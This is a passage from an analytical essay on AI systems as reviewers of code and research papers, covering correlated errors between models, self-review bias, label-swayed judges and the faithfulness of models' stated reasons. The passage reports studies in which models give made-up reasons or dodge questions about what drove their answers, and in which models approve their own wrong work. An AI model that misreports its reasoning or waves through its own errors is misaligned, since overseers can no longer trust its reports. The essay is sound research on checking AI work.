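Their table of shared failures shows how misleading an overall failure rate can be. One program from Irvine failed on 936 of the million inputs, or less than 0.1%. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 inputs, and the Irvine program failed on all of them too. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. This is an extreme pair, and two programs can fail on the same input with different wrong outputs, which a comparison would expose. But it shows that a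 program can be right 99.9% of the time and still give no correct answers on the inputs where another program fails.

Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision of the experiment. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, with the reference point either between the other two or at one end. Knight and Leveson, who had already corrected the specification after an earlier experiment, attribute these mistakes to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of mathematics and not to the specification.

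About half of the faults in Knight and Leveson's experiment involved two or more programs. One explanation they offer is that compilers and tests remove one-off slips and leave common misconceptions. If so, reviewers disproportionately see faults that other people would also have made. A benchmark full of one-off slips would then make a reviewer look better than it is.

The experiment used one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson warn that the result may not extend to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse them of misrepresenting it. The study shows that extra versions help less than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that they are useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tests programs written by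 AI agents, using 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. It reports that groups of versions are still more reliable on average than single programs.

### Language models that give the same wrong answer

Knight and Leveson studied people writing programs, not reviewing them. But a reviewer often has to work out the right answer to tell that the author's is wrong, and in doing so it can make the same mistake as the author.

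Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer. They analysed the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another, Helm. When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. On the other leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

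The 60% covers only the questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the miss rate in the survival formula. Suppose a reviewer answers each question and approves the author's answer if the two match. If the reviewer also gets wrong half of the questions the author got wrong, a 60% match rate among those means it approves 30% of the author's errors. If the wrong answers were random, it would approve about 17%.

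Buying the reviewer from a different company may not help much. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than comparable models from different companies. Accuracy mattered more, and this agreement rose by more than 5 points for each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy. On the larger leaderboard, however, a shared company added nearly 7 points and a shared architecture nearly 8, and accuracy made a smaller difference. The larger set consists of models whose details are public, many of them variants of one another, so each result may be right for the models it covers.

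Some of this agreement has less worrying causes. Some wrong options on a test are more tempting than others, so even people who had never met would choose the same wrong answer more often than random guessers would. The answer key can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 160 questions that all 37 models in a comparison got wrong, and attributes some of the near-unanimous answers to flaws in the test. Accurate models make fewer errors, and flawed or deceptive questions probably account for a larger share of them, which could partly explain why their errors are more alike.

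Kim, Garg and colleagues had a strong model judge other models by using its answers as the answer key. The judge gave most weaker models higher marks than they deserved, especially those related to it, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It gave stronger models lower marks than they deserved because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A reviewer likewise misses errors it shares with the author and objects to correct work when only the reviewer is wrong.

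Free-form reviews show a similar pattern. In the *Nature* study, criticisms from two AI reviewers matched 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers.

### The same model in a new session

The hardest case for independence is a model that reviews its own work in a new session. The new session removes the earlier conversation but not the model's training, so it can help only with blind spots that came from the conversation.

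There is good evidence that a model can judge its own work less accurately when it reviews that work in the conversation where it was written. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real software problems and then rate whether each patch was correct. They measured the chance that a patch that passed its tests was rated higher than one that failed. This chance was 0.99 when the model rated its patch in a new conversation, 0.92 when it did so one turn after writing the patch, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same response. Ratings rose most for incorrect patches, which is the worst kind of error for a safeguard because it can let faulty work through.

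A value of 0.99 would mean that the model shared hardly any blind spots with itself once the conversation was removed. Other experiments with fresh sessions had much less encouraging results.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) originally concluded that review in a fresh session beats every kind of same-session review. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and separate sessions planted five errors in each. The model then reviewed each text, either in the session that had produced it or in a new one that contained only the text. Song scored the reviews with F1, which ranges from 0 to 100 and is high only if a reviewer finds many of the planted errors and raises few other objections.

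Fresh sessions scored higher than same-session reviews in the first of three runs (37.2 to 25.7) but lower in the second (25.0 to 28.6). Song later excluded the third same-session run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results file, so it is unclear whether a model produced them. On the remaining runs, fresh sessions lead by only 28.6 to 27.1, which could easily be chance (p = 0.26). Song still concludes in the revised version that a fresh review is better than a second review in the old session, which scored 21.7.

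A follow-up from October 2026 weakens the original claim further. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, a small single-author preprint that reuses these texts and reviews, also compares which errors each kind of review found. Of the errors that either a fresh or a same-session review found, both found 60%. Two fresh reviews shared 52% and two same-session reviews 62%. So there is no clear sign that a new session changes which errors the model notices. (The fresh sessions also did not see the original request, so the comparison changes two things at once.)

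These experiments used planted errors, so they can't show how a model handles its own mistakes. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured that most directly in *Verification Mirage*. They asked six small open models questions about medical images, then had each model check its own answers in a new session. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers.

That could mean the models are lenient with every model's answers. Jin and colleagues therefore had each model judge wrong answers from all six, without revealing which model had given them. They adjusted for the fact that some models accept more answers than others and that some models' errors are easier to accept. All six were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At those odds, a model that accepted half of another model's wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own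 comparable wrong answers.

Even when the models answered the same question again without seeing their first answer, they made the same error or a compatible one 79% of the time. Their approvals also seem to have depended little on the evidence. When Jin and colleagues replaced the image with a similar one, about two-thirds of the mistaken approvals and a slightly higher share of the correct ones stayed the same.

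Asking the reviewer a narrower question worked better. In Jin and colleagues' protocol, the model answers the original question again and identifies a visible detail that would distinguish its answer from the proposed one, such as which side of the body a shadow is on. A new session then looks for that detail without seeing either answer, and the result determines whether the approval stands. This cut the acceptance of wrong answers by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that only hid the proposed answer. All the steps used the same model, so a better procedure can partly make up for the reviewer having the same training as the author.

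The errors also persisted when the models used their own verdicts as feedback. After five rounds of answering and checking, between 67% and 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and still judged correct by the model. The models corrected at most 6%. These are small models on a difficult visual task, and larger ones may well do better, but an author should not treat five runs of the same check as five independent checks.

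Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, seem to report the opposite, that models can often recognise security flaws in their own code. They returned 89 programs, each with a security flaw confirmed by a mathematical solver, to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models recognised 70 of the 89 (79%) as vulnerable.

But all 89 programs were vulnerable. Because the test included no sound code, it can't measure how often the models object to sound code, and a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%. One of the five models, Mistral Large, did flag all 17 of its programs, and the test can't show whether it recognized the flaws or would have flagged any program. The experiment also has no second reviewer, so it can't show whether a different model would have caught the 19 programs that these models missed. Blain and Noiseux founded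 the company whose tool found the flaws, so they have an interest in how common and how hard to detect these flaws appear.

Asking the models to write secure code only reduced the share of vulnerable programs from 65% to 61%. But if a test with sound code found few false objections, a model that recognises its mistakes four times out of five in review would still be a useful reviewer of its own work, at least for the kinds of mistake that someone knows to ask about.

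### Difference or ability

Song's second experiment adds reviewers from other companies. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed the same 30 texts with their 150 planted errors, which brought the total to 900 review sessions. The reviewers only listed their objections, unlike those in an experiment described later, who return rewritten programs. The main comparison gives each pair of reviewers two reviews per text:

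| Pair of reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Two by the author's model, in new sessions | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| One by the author's model, one by GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| The same mixed pair, on 29 of the 30 texts | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |
| Two by GPT-5.4, on the same 29 texts | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |

The mixed pair found 14 percentage points more of the errors than two reviews by the author's model (p = 0.006 after correction for multiple comparisons). As Song acknowledges, the experiment can't show whether this gain came from using a different model or from GPT-5.4 being better at finding these errors. A single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as two reviews by the author's model combined. The mixed pair's lead over two GPT-5.4 reviews was only 4 points, with a 95% interval from −2 to 10.

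The two models also tended to miss the same errors. GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all the errors but 69% of those that the author's model had missed. A second model still added a good deal, but the mixed pair found 85 errors, compared with the roughly 96 expected if the misses had been independent.

Using a different model as the reviewer did not guarantee better reviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 24.0 and 27.0 on F1, depending on whether it saw the original request, while fresh reviews by the author's model scored 28.6. The type of work may also matter. On tutorials, every outside reviewer scored higher than every same-model review, but on code the fresh same-model reviews did best. Song did not test these differences for significance.

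There are several reasons to treat even the main result with caution. A program decided whether each objection matched a planted error, and it could count an objection that named the right line but didn't identify the error. The program also searched for Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 reviews by the author's model in the main comparison were in English, so it may have undercounted the errors that model found. The results also varied widely between runs. Depending on which runs one combines, the mixed pair found 45% to 57% of the errors, and two reviews by the author's model found 30% to 43%.

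Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied many more models and came closer to holding ability constant. They tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems with known answers, and compared how the same reviewer did on its own solutions, those of related models and those of unrelated models. They measured the gain from review as the accuracy of the solutions a reviewer approves minus the accuracy of all the solutions. If 60% of an author's solutions are correct and 75% of the approved ones are, the gain is 15 percentage points.

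Review helped least when models checked their own solutions and most when they checked those of unrelated models. The benefit shrank as the two models' solutions became more alike. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to approve their own or their family's wrong solutions, but slightly less likely to approve wrong solutions from unrelated models.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues suggest that one reason self-review brings only small gains is that some models already check their work while writing it. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models but only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 models. Gains are also limited when the author model is strong, since a reviewer can raise accuracy by at most 5 percentage points if 95% of the solutions are already correct. A small gain from self-review is therefore not always a sign of bias.

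Strong authors also make errors that are harder to find. *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests whether models can check solutions to very difficult mathematics problems, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were both worst at rejecting Gemini's wrong answers. Those answers were probably just hard to refute, since a bias in Gemini's own favour would not explain GPT-5's result. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three models, could not find the stronger models' errors even though it came from a different company.

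A better test would have each of two equally strong models review both its own work and the other's. If it helps in itself for the reviewer to differ from the author, each model should do better on the other's work than on its own. A gap in ability can't produce that pattern, because the better reviewer would do better on both. Jin and colleagues did essentially this with six models, and their result is the best evidence here that difference matters apart from ability. None of these studies has run such a test on long papers or whole programs with the strongest current models.

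A capable model from another company seems the best choice of reviewer today. A weak model from another company may well be worse than the author's own model in a new session. A reviewer's high score on planted faults should count for less if those faults came from a different source than the work under review.

### A preference for model-written papers

Changing models does not help against a bias that the models share. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) looked for such a bias by simulating a conference. They took 100 human-written ICLR submissions and had DeepSeek models write 100 papers on the same topics. A DeepSeek model then played the reviewers, the area chair and the authors replying to the reviews.

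The model-written papers got higher scores in 66% of the pairs and the human-written ones in 26%, with the rest tied. The simulated conference accepted 78% of the model-written papers and 49% of the human ones. The same preference appeared when GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 did the reviewing, so a bias in DeepSeek toward its own papers does not fully explain it.

The model-written papers could have been better, so Li, Gu and colleagues asked human annotators to compare the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps in favour of the model. The annotators chose the human paper 57% of the time and the model's 33%. If the scores reflected quality, one would expect the model's papers to have their clearest advantage in these pairs. But the pairs are few and were chosen for their unusual scores, so we can infer little from them about how large the bias is across all 100 pairs.

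In a more controlled test, a model polished the wording of human papers without changing their content. After it polished 40% of the text, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, close to the simulated conference's acceptance threshold of 6. This suggests that the reviewers respond to style, although polishing can also make a paper clearer, which arguably deserves a slightly higher score.

The invented data in the model-written papers was a more serious problem than their style. To save time, Li, Gu and colleagues had the model predict the results of its experiments instead of running them, and the simulated conference accepted 78 of the resulting papers. Using a different model or a new session for the review would not have helped much, because a plausible invented number looks the same as a real one. A reviewer would need the code and the raw data to tell them apart.

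## What makes an objection inspectable and a refusal reasoned

Even a reviewer that shares none of the author's blind spots will sometimes object to sound work. Someone then has to decide who is right, often an editor or manager who knows less about the subject than either side. If the objection is inspectable, that person can check it without redoing the review.

### The parts of an objection

A complete objection has five parts: the place in the work, the claim about what is wrong there, the standard the work breaches, the evidence, and what would resolve the matter. A reviewer of the invoice function might write that line 12 grants access when the account number is missing (place and claim), although the access rule lets only the account holder open an invoice (standard). The reviewer might add that a call with an empty account number returned somebody's invoice (evidence) and that refusing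 such calls would fix the problem (resolution). The programmer can check this evidence in a few seconds by repeating the call.

In the *Nature* study, Kim, Yoon and colleagues split each review point into a target, a criticism and its evidence. An editor can infer little about the criticism from the target alone, because two reviewers may object to the same figure for different reasons, such as missing error bars and an illegible colour scheme. Such differences were common. A given AI reviewer commented on the same part of the paper for 64% of a human reviewer's points, but made the same complaint for only 27%.

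The standard should be listed separately because reviewers and authors often agree on the facts but disagree about the rule. In the CERN case, the expert accepted that the paper left out the details GPT-5.2 asked for, and denied only that anyone had to publish them. If the review had stated the rule behind its objection, an editor could have seen that the dispute was about that rule.

A reviewer who states what would resolve an objection is committed to that standard. An author told only that the analysis is "not robust" can't know when she has done enough. The reviewing tool that Kim, Yoon and colleagues released pairs every criticism with a suggested edit to the manuscript or, if the author supplied code, to the code.

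Their paper prints criticisms by a human and an AI reviewer of the same manuscript, which concerns molecular dynamics, the simulation of how molecules move. One objection from each shows the difference:

| Part | Human reviewer | AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Place | The manuscript's second figure | A central calculation, in the text and the code |
| Claim | The comparison leaves out a rival method, Car–Parrinello dynamics | Nothing protects the calculation when its inputs become too similar |
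| Standard | Compare with methods in common use | A method that claims to run unsupervised should be stable |
| Evidence | The rival is common (no source given) | Three quotations and a reported test run |
| Resolution | At least mention the rival in the main text | Stabilise the calculation or report how close it came to failing |

The human objection is two sentences long, and a specialist could probably judge it in a minute, but an outsider would have to take the reviewer's word that the rival method is common. In the other printed comment, the same reviewer asks whether the authors would recommend combining their method with some more demanding ones. That may be a good idea for a future paper, but the reviewer names no fault, so there is nothing to confirm or refute.

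Only the AI reviewers were told to support each claim with quotations, so the contrast may come more from those instructions than from any difference between humans and models.

### Following the AI objection through its evidence

The simulation describes each new arrangement of a molecule as a combination of quantum states already computed for other arrangements, which the paper calls training states. To find the right combination, the program solves a generalised eigenvalue problem:

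$$H\mathbf{x} = E\,S\,\mathbf{x}$$

$H$ contains the energy terms, $\mathbf{x}$ the weights of the training states and $E$ the resulting energy. The overlap matrix $S$ records how similar the training states are. For two states with overlap $s$, its eigenvalues are $1+s$ and $1-s$. If the states are identical, $s = 1$, the smaller eigenvalue is zero and the standard solver fails. At $s = 0.9999$, the larger eigenvalue is about 20,000 times the smaller, and small numerical errors can grow by roughly that factor.

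The AI reviewer claims that the paper has no safeguard against this, so a long simulation that keeps adding similar states could fail unpredictably. It supports the claim by quoting the manuscript, the code and the documentation of SciPy, a widely used library of numerical routines.

The sentence quoted from the manuscript confirms that the method depends on this calculation. No single quotation can show that the manuscript never mentions a safeguard, so a third party has to search the whole text to check that.

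The code passes $S$ to SciPy's solver, `eigh(H, S)`, without checking it at that point. This is better evidence, but an earlier part of the program might discard near-duplicate states before building $S$, so the third party also has to trace how $S$ is built.

According to SciPy's documentation, the solver reports an error if the matrix is not positive definite, that is, if any of its eigenvalues is zero or negative. This supports the objection. The quotation also includes a more alarming warning about wrong results with no error, but that warning applies to matrices that lack the symmetry an overlap matrix has by definition. A hurried reader could easily mistake it for further support.

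The AI reviewer reports that it ran the solver on an overlap matrix $S$ with a zero eigenvalue and got an error. Anyone can repeat this test, but it shows only what happens once the training states have become redundant. The objection also depends on whether the paper's own simulations come close to that point, and the reviewer has no evidence that they do. It asks the authors to stabilise the calculation or report how well-conditioned $S$ was in their runs. A log of the smallest eigenvalue of $S$ would largely settle whether those runs were at risk.

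The objection is therefore inspectable. Inspection shows that the quoted code has no safeguard where it calls the solver, as the objection claims, but does not settle the stronger claim that the reported simulations can fail unpredictably.

### Well cited and wrong

An objection can have all five parts and still be false. When Claude Opus 4.5 objected that the air pollution paper ignored a known bias in climate models, it quoted a real sentence about the paper's method for calculating future pollution and correctly stated that these models underestimate pollution in East Asia. But the expert pointed to lines 489–496 and an equation that adjusts the models to measurements from 2012 to 2017. His reply was a better objection than Claude's because anyone with the manuscript can check those lines.

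*ReviewScore* (2025), a method for detecting misinformed reviews, handles such cases by breaking an argument into premises and rating the truth of each. Here the premise about climate models is true and the premise about the paper is false. The method also counts a question as misinformed if the paper already answers it, which catches false claims of omission phrased as questions.

In the *Nature* study, experts rated the evidence only for criticisms they had already judged correct. GPT-5.2's 97% score for evidence therefore doesn't measure how convincing the evidence for the false criticisms looked, so it doesn't show that a well-supported criticism is safe to accept.

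The scientists needed a little over four hours on average to assess the reviews of one paper. The manuscripts averaged 8,820 words, and the median paper came with 18 code files. A reviewer as cheap to run as AAAI's can create hours of work for authors and editors, even if most of its objections are sound.

A second model could do some of the checking. Kim, Yoon and colleagues found that models agreed with the experts' ratings about as often as a second expert did. But they also report failings in the models, including leniency toward technically detailed criticisms, and a well-cited but false objection is likely to be technically detailed.

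### When a refusal is reasoned

An editor can confirm every objection in a review and still not know why the reviewer rejected the paper. A refusal is reasoned if it meets four conditions:

1. The author could have known the standard before submitting the work.
2. Under that standard, the stated faults are enough to justify the verdict.
3. The reviewer would treat other work with the same faults in the same way.
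4. The stated faults are what moved the reviewer to refuse.

An author cannot check any of these from a score alone, and the score may not match the comments beside it. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) describes a case in which ChatGPT-4o criticised a study's sampling and its survey's unknown response rate, yet gave it the highest score. In other cases, a human had given a paper a low score, and the model named similar limitations in a more positive tone but did not lower its own score.

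A list of faults is also not a reason for refusal, because accepted papers have faults too. *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of AI-assisted reviewing, examined 804 human reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS and found an average of 5.93 weaknesses named in reviews of rejected papers and 5.24 in reviews of accepted papers. A reviewer who lists six faults needs to say which of them would justify rejection on their own. The AI reviews of the agent-written papers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment buried the fatal faults among minor ones.

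An explanation written after the verdict to justify it is harder to recognise, because it may cite real faults and a published standard. Suppose a reviewer decides to reject a paper because of its clumsy English, then finds a statistical weakness to cite. The weakness may be genuine, but repairing it would bring the author no closer to acceptance, and a paper with the same weakness and better English would be accepted. This refusal breaks the third and fourth conditions, but nobody could tell by reading it.

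### Whether models' stated reasons match what drives their answers

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark of faithfulness in reasoning models, notes that the term has no agreed definition and that a complete account would have to interpret the model's internal calculations. Experiments therefore usually change part of the input or of the model's reasoning, then compare the effect on the answer with what the explanation mentions.

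*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) illustrates faithful explanation with a sentence about Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. A model judges the behaviour, and the experimenter then adds the word "secretly" to the sentence. If the judgement changes, the added word caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention that word.

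An experimenter can also interfere with the model's reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts a hint that leads a model to leave an expected item out of a list, then asks the model why the item is missing. Some replies disclose the hint, but most give a made-up reason or evade the question.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) is the study closest to reviewing. It had models compare two summaries of the same document, one by a language model and one by older software. The summaries stayed the same, but the models saw them with no labels, true labels, swapped labels or a credible-looking badge that carried no information. Both the verdicts and the explanations shifted toward the labels. The researchers also checked whether swapping the labels changed the justification even when the verdict stayed the same. An explanation that changes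 with the label when the text has not changed is a poor guide to the text's merits.

Their remedy is to have the model first write notes on each criterion, with quotations, which it can't edit afterwards. It then scores the summaries from those notes alone and ranks them by score. This made the judges considerably less sensitive to labels. A venue could require the same of an AI reviewer. It is safer to hide the label as well, because a label that the model sees while taking notes can still influence which quotations it picks.

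Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable conclusion by asking whether explanations help others predict what a model will do. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. Five other models then predict its answer for a similar real patient who differs in at most two details, once with the explanation and once without. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

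$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If explanations raise the accuracy of predictions from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30% of the possible improvement. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations were more useful than those of other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. So the explanations seem to contain some information about the model that wrote them, beyond the information about the case that any competent model could provide.

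Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between going straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It went straight, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved. A refusal explained this way would fail the third condition as well as the fourth, because the model broke its stated rule in a case where the rule applied equally.

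These results make it reasonable to treat a model's stated reasons as evidence about its verdict, but not as a record of how the model reached that verdict. The tasks were also much simpler than reviewing a paper. Mayne and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about short descriptions, whereas a manuscript contains thousands of details that could influence a reviewer without appearing in the review.

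### The repair test

An author or editor can test a refusal by fixing only the fault the reviewer cited, resubmitting the work and seeing whether the verdict changes. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) call a stated factor necessary if changing it would change the output, and sufficient if keeping it while removing other information that could vary leaves the output the same.

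A model may give different verdicts on the same text, so the test should be repeated in fresh sessions. Suppose an AI reviewer refuses the invoice function in 18 of 20 sessions and cites the missing account number. After the programmer repairs that line, it refuses in 3 of 20. She should also try an edit of similar size that leaves the fault in place, such as renaming some variables. If the reviewer still refuses in 17 of 20 sessions after that edit, the repair probably caused the drop in refusals. Without this comparison, she could not rule out that the reviewer was responding to tidier code, as the simulated reviewers in *LLM-REVal* responded to polished prose.

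The reason a reviewer gives for refusing may be true even if the reviewer refuses again after the problem is fixed. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) gives the example of a family whose application for public housing in the United States fails because its assets exceed the limit. The family also owns a suitable home, which would disqualify it on its own, but a model's explanation mentions only the assets. If the family reduces its assets and applies again, it will be refused again, although the explanation was correct.

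Arunkumar V studied seven sets of rules for computer access and public benefits, in which a program can compute every reason for a denial exactly. Each reason is a set of facts that is enough for denial, so changing some facts can reverse the denial only if the changes break every such set. One change may do this if the reasons share a fact, such as the user's role, but usually they don't. In six of the seven systems, 95% to 100% of denials with at least two reasons could not be reversed by repairing any single reason. Papers also commonly have several serious faults, so many honest refusals would fail a test that repairs only one fault.

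The study also had 20 models explain these denials. For denials with several reasons, the strongest commercial models cited facts that could reverse the decision if changed 92% to 99% of the time, compared with 23% to 70% for the smallest open models. With four or more independent reasons, the commercial models' average fell to 84%. Asking three small models what the person should change barely helped. Asking for every rule that caused the denial raised the success rate of 14 open models by 14 to 61 percentage points.

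When other models were asked whether the reasons in these explanations were correct, they approved 84% to 89% of the explanations, and their judgments hardly distinguished the ones that would help from the ones that wouldn't. When they were asked whether acting on the explanation would get the request approved, the best judge distinguished them almost perfectly. Editors would therefore do better to ask a reviewer "If the author fixes this, will you accept the paper?" than "Is this fault real?"

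In this study, rules made the decisions and the models only explained them, so the results show whether explanations are complete, not whether a model faithfully explains its own verdict. Also, no program can list every sufficient reason for rejecting a research paper. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) tested a model that sorts alerts about possible money laundering. The changes it named would flip the decision 41% of the time when the system only retrieved evidence, and 58% of the time when it also checked its explanations against altered cases.

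Researchers can also run the test in reverse by damaging a sound paper. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) alters a step in a paper's argument, such as a reported result, so that the conclusion no longer follows. It then compares the reviews of the two versions for comments on soundness, share of positive statements and score, and finds that automatic reviewers fail to detect the faulty reasoning. If a reviewer still praises a paper's reasoning in the same way after that reasoning has been removed, the praise was not based on it.

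A failed repair test is most informative when the author has properly repaired every cited fault. If the reviewer still refuses consistently, the cited faults don't fully explain the refusal. The reviewer may have left out another fault that was enough to justify refusing, or something else may have driven the refusal from the start. The test can't distinguish these, but in either case the refusal misled the author about what approval required.

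An objection can pass the test and still be wrong. A reviewer who mistakes a correct number for an error will approve the work once the author replaces it with a wrong one. Detecting this mistake requires a standard that doesn't come from the reviewer.

### Specifications as the standard of review

Zietsman (2026) argued that AI code review is circular without a specification of what the program should do. A reviewer that has only the code can check whether it is consistent and looks sensible, but not whether it does what its users wanted. Zietsman recommends specifications that a computer can run. For example, one might require that, given ten items and a page size of five, the second page contain items six to ten, and running it would show whether the program passes or fails.

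The argument combines three hypotheses with very different amounts of support:

| Hypothesis | Status |
|---|---|
| Without a specification, AI reviewers miss what the AI author missed | Partly tested in three small experiments |
| Writing executable specifications turns an open-ended problem into one that analysis can settle | Untested |
| The faults that specifications can't catch form a limited remainder, which is the proper job of AI review | Untested; the categories are Zietsman's own |

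Each experiment used five short functions with one planted bug in each. In the first experiment, the bugs were textbook mistakes such as a wrong leap-year rule. Claude found all five in every run without a specification, which counts against the general form of the first hypothesis.

The second experiment used bugs that break professional conventions. At first, the descriptions inside the functions inadvertently included those conventions, so Claude could compare the code with them. After Zietsman replaced the descriptions with neutral ones, Claude still caught three bugs every time and a fourth in four runs out of five. It never noticed that one function used the wrong kind of interpolation to estimate interest rates. In all five runs, it raised a concern about sorting instead and declared the function correct.

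The third experiment tested four reviewing systems, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, on more obscure conventions, although Amazon's system ran on an Anthropic model. One function swapped the fuel reserves that international rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Claude's reviews described the swapped values as the official ones in every run, while Google's Gemini caught the error every time. All four systems missed a breach of a medical coding rule in all 20 runs.

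The executable specifications caught all 15 bugs, but this was almost guaranteed because their writer knew where the bugs were. A specification written before the code might not have covered those cases. Because the bugs were planted, the experiments can show gaps in the reviewers' knowledge but not whether an author and a reviewer make the same mistakes. The AI reviewers were not meant to have specifications, and the only descriptions they had were accidental ones in the second experiment, so the experiments don't measure how much a specification would help.

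A specification in ordinary prose may not be enough. Zietsman cites work by Jin and Chen in which models often rejected correct code when comparing it with written requirements, and more elaborate prompts made this worse. He also cites a study in which developers adopted far more of an AI reviewer's suggestions when it worked from human-written specifications, but adoption doesn't show that the reviewer found more faults.

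The modest version of the argument is still convincing. A model's training may cover the leap-year rule, but someone has to specify which customers a particular company allows to open an invoice. A written rule also gives the programmer the fair notice that a reasoned refusal requires. Zietsman acknowledges that the rule may be wrong, in which case a program that satisfies it will pass every check and still fail its users.

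### Formal proof

This problem is clearest in mathematics, where checks are strictest. *Ten Digits on a Train* (Colbrook, 2026) describes working with AI on two problems that required proof of the answer's accuracy. The AI quickly produced accurate numbers and plausible proof strategies, but several of the strategies failed. One argument looked complete but omitted a necessary check. A human reader can overlook such a gap because the surrounding prose is fluent.

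Lean, a programming language for mathematics, is designed to rule this out. A mathematician writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows. A missing step stops the check. Anyone can rerun it on their own computer without trusting the author or understanding the proof, so no other form of review is as easy to inspect. (They should also confirm that the file doesn't slip in the difficult part as an unproved assumption.)

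But Lean checks a proof only against the theorem as written. Suppose someone wants to prove the unsolved conjecture that there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A correct formal statement is that for every number $N$ there is a prime $p$ greater than $N$ such that $p + 2$ is also prime. If the author forgets to write "greater than $N$", then $p = 3$ works for every $N$, and Lean accepts a one-line proof. The proof is valid, but it shows only that at least one pair of twin primes exists.

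Rerunning the check will not expose this mistake. To find it, someone who understands the intended theorem has to read the formal statement and every definition it uses. This is usually far less work than checking the proof, although a result in an advanced field may rest on long chains of definitions.

In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs, and warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. For a manuscript with a Lean proof, a reviewer can rerun the check and concentrate on whether the formal theorem matches the one in the text. For the others, a referee has to follow the argument line by line. A valid proof, formal or not, doesn't establish that the theorem is new or interesting.

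When Lean rejects a proof, it points to the step that failed and applies the same published rules to everyone, so the refusal is reasoned. But it rejects only that proof, and the theorem may still be true.

### Human referees give poor reasons too

One objection is that these conditions are stricter than any that journals have set for human referees, who send vague reports, apply private standards and sometimes reject a paper for reasons they don't mention. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) tests how well the strengths and weaknesses that ICLR reviewers listed predict their ratings. On a scale where 1 is perfect, word counts alone scored 0.43, and adding the categories of strengths and weaknesses raised this only to 0.49. The listed reasons may have had little to do with the ratings, or the categories may have been too coarse, since a label such as "experiments"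 can cover both a missing comparison and a fatal flaw.

The objection is right that a venue should compare an AI reviewer with the referees it actually has. If both give equally poor reasons, authors lose little in any single review when a model replaces a human. But the same poor reason can do more damage when it comes from a model. A referee with an odd private standard affects only the few papers he reviews, while one model can apply that standard to every paper at a conference, leaving authors no chance of getting a reviewer who thinks differently.

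Models are also much easier to test than human referees. A referee remembers a paper he has rejected, so an editor can't show him twenty slightly different versions and compare his verdicts. An editor can do this with a model in an afternoon. Before letting an AI reviewer refuse submissions, a venue can run the repair test on a sample of old ones and find out how often the stated reasons explain the verdict.

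## How a mistaken review can be challenged

Testing an AI reviewer on old submissions doesn't help an author whose sound paper it has just rejected. She needs someone to look at the verdict again and change it. A working challenge has five parts:

1. standing, meaning that the rules let the affected person object
2. access to the reasons for the verdict and the evidence behind them
3. a decider who is not the original reviewer
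4. power for that decider to change the verdict
5. a recorded answer that tells the person whether the challenge succeeded and why

If an editor gives an author a careful hearing but can't reverse the rejection, the paper stays rejected even though the author has four of the five parts.

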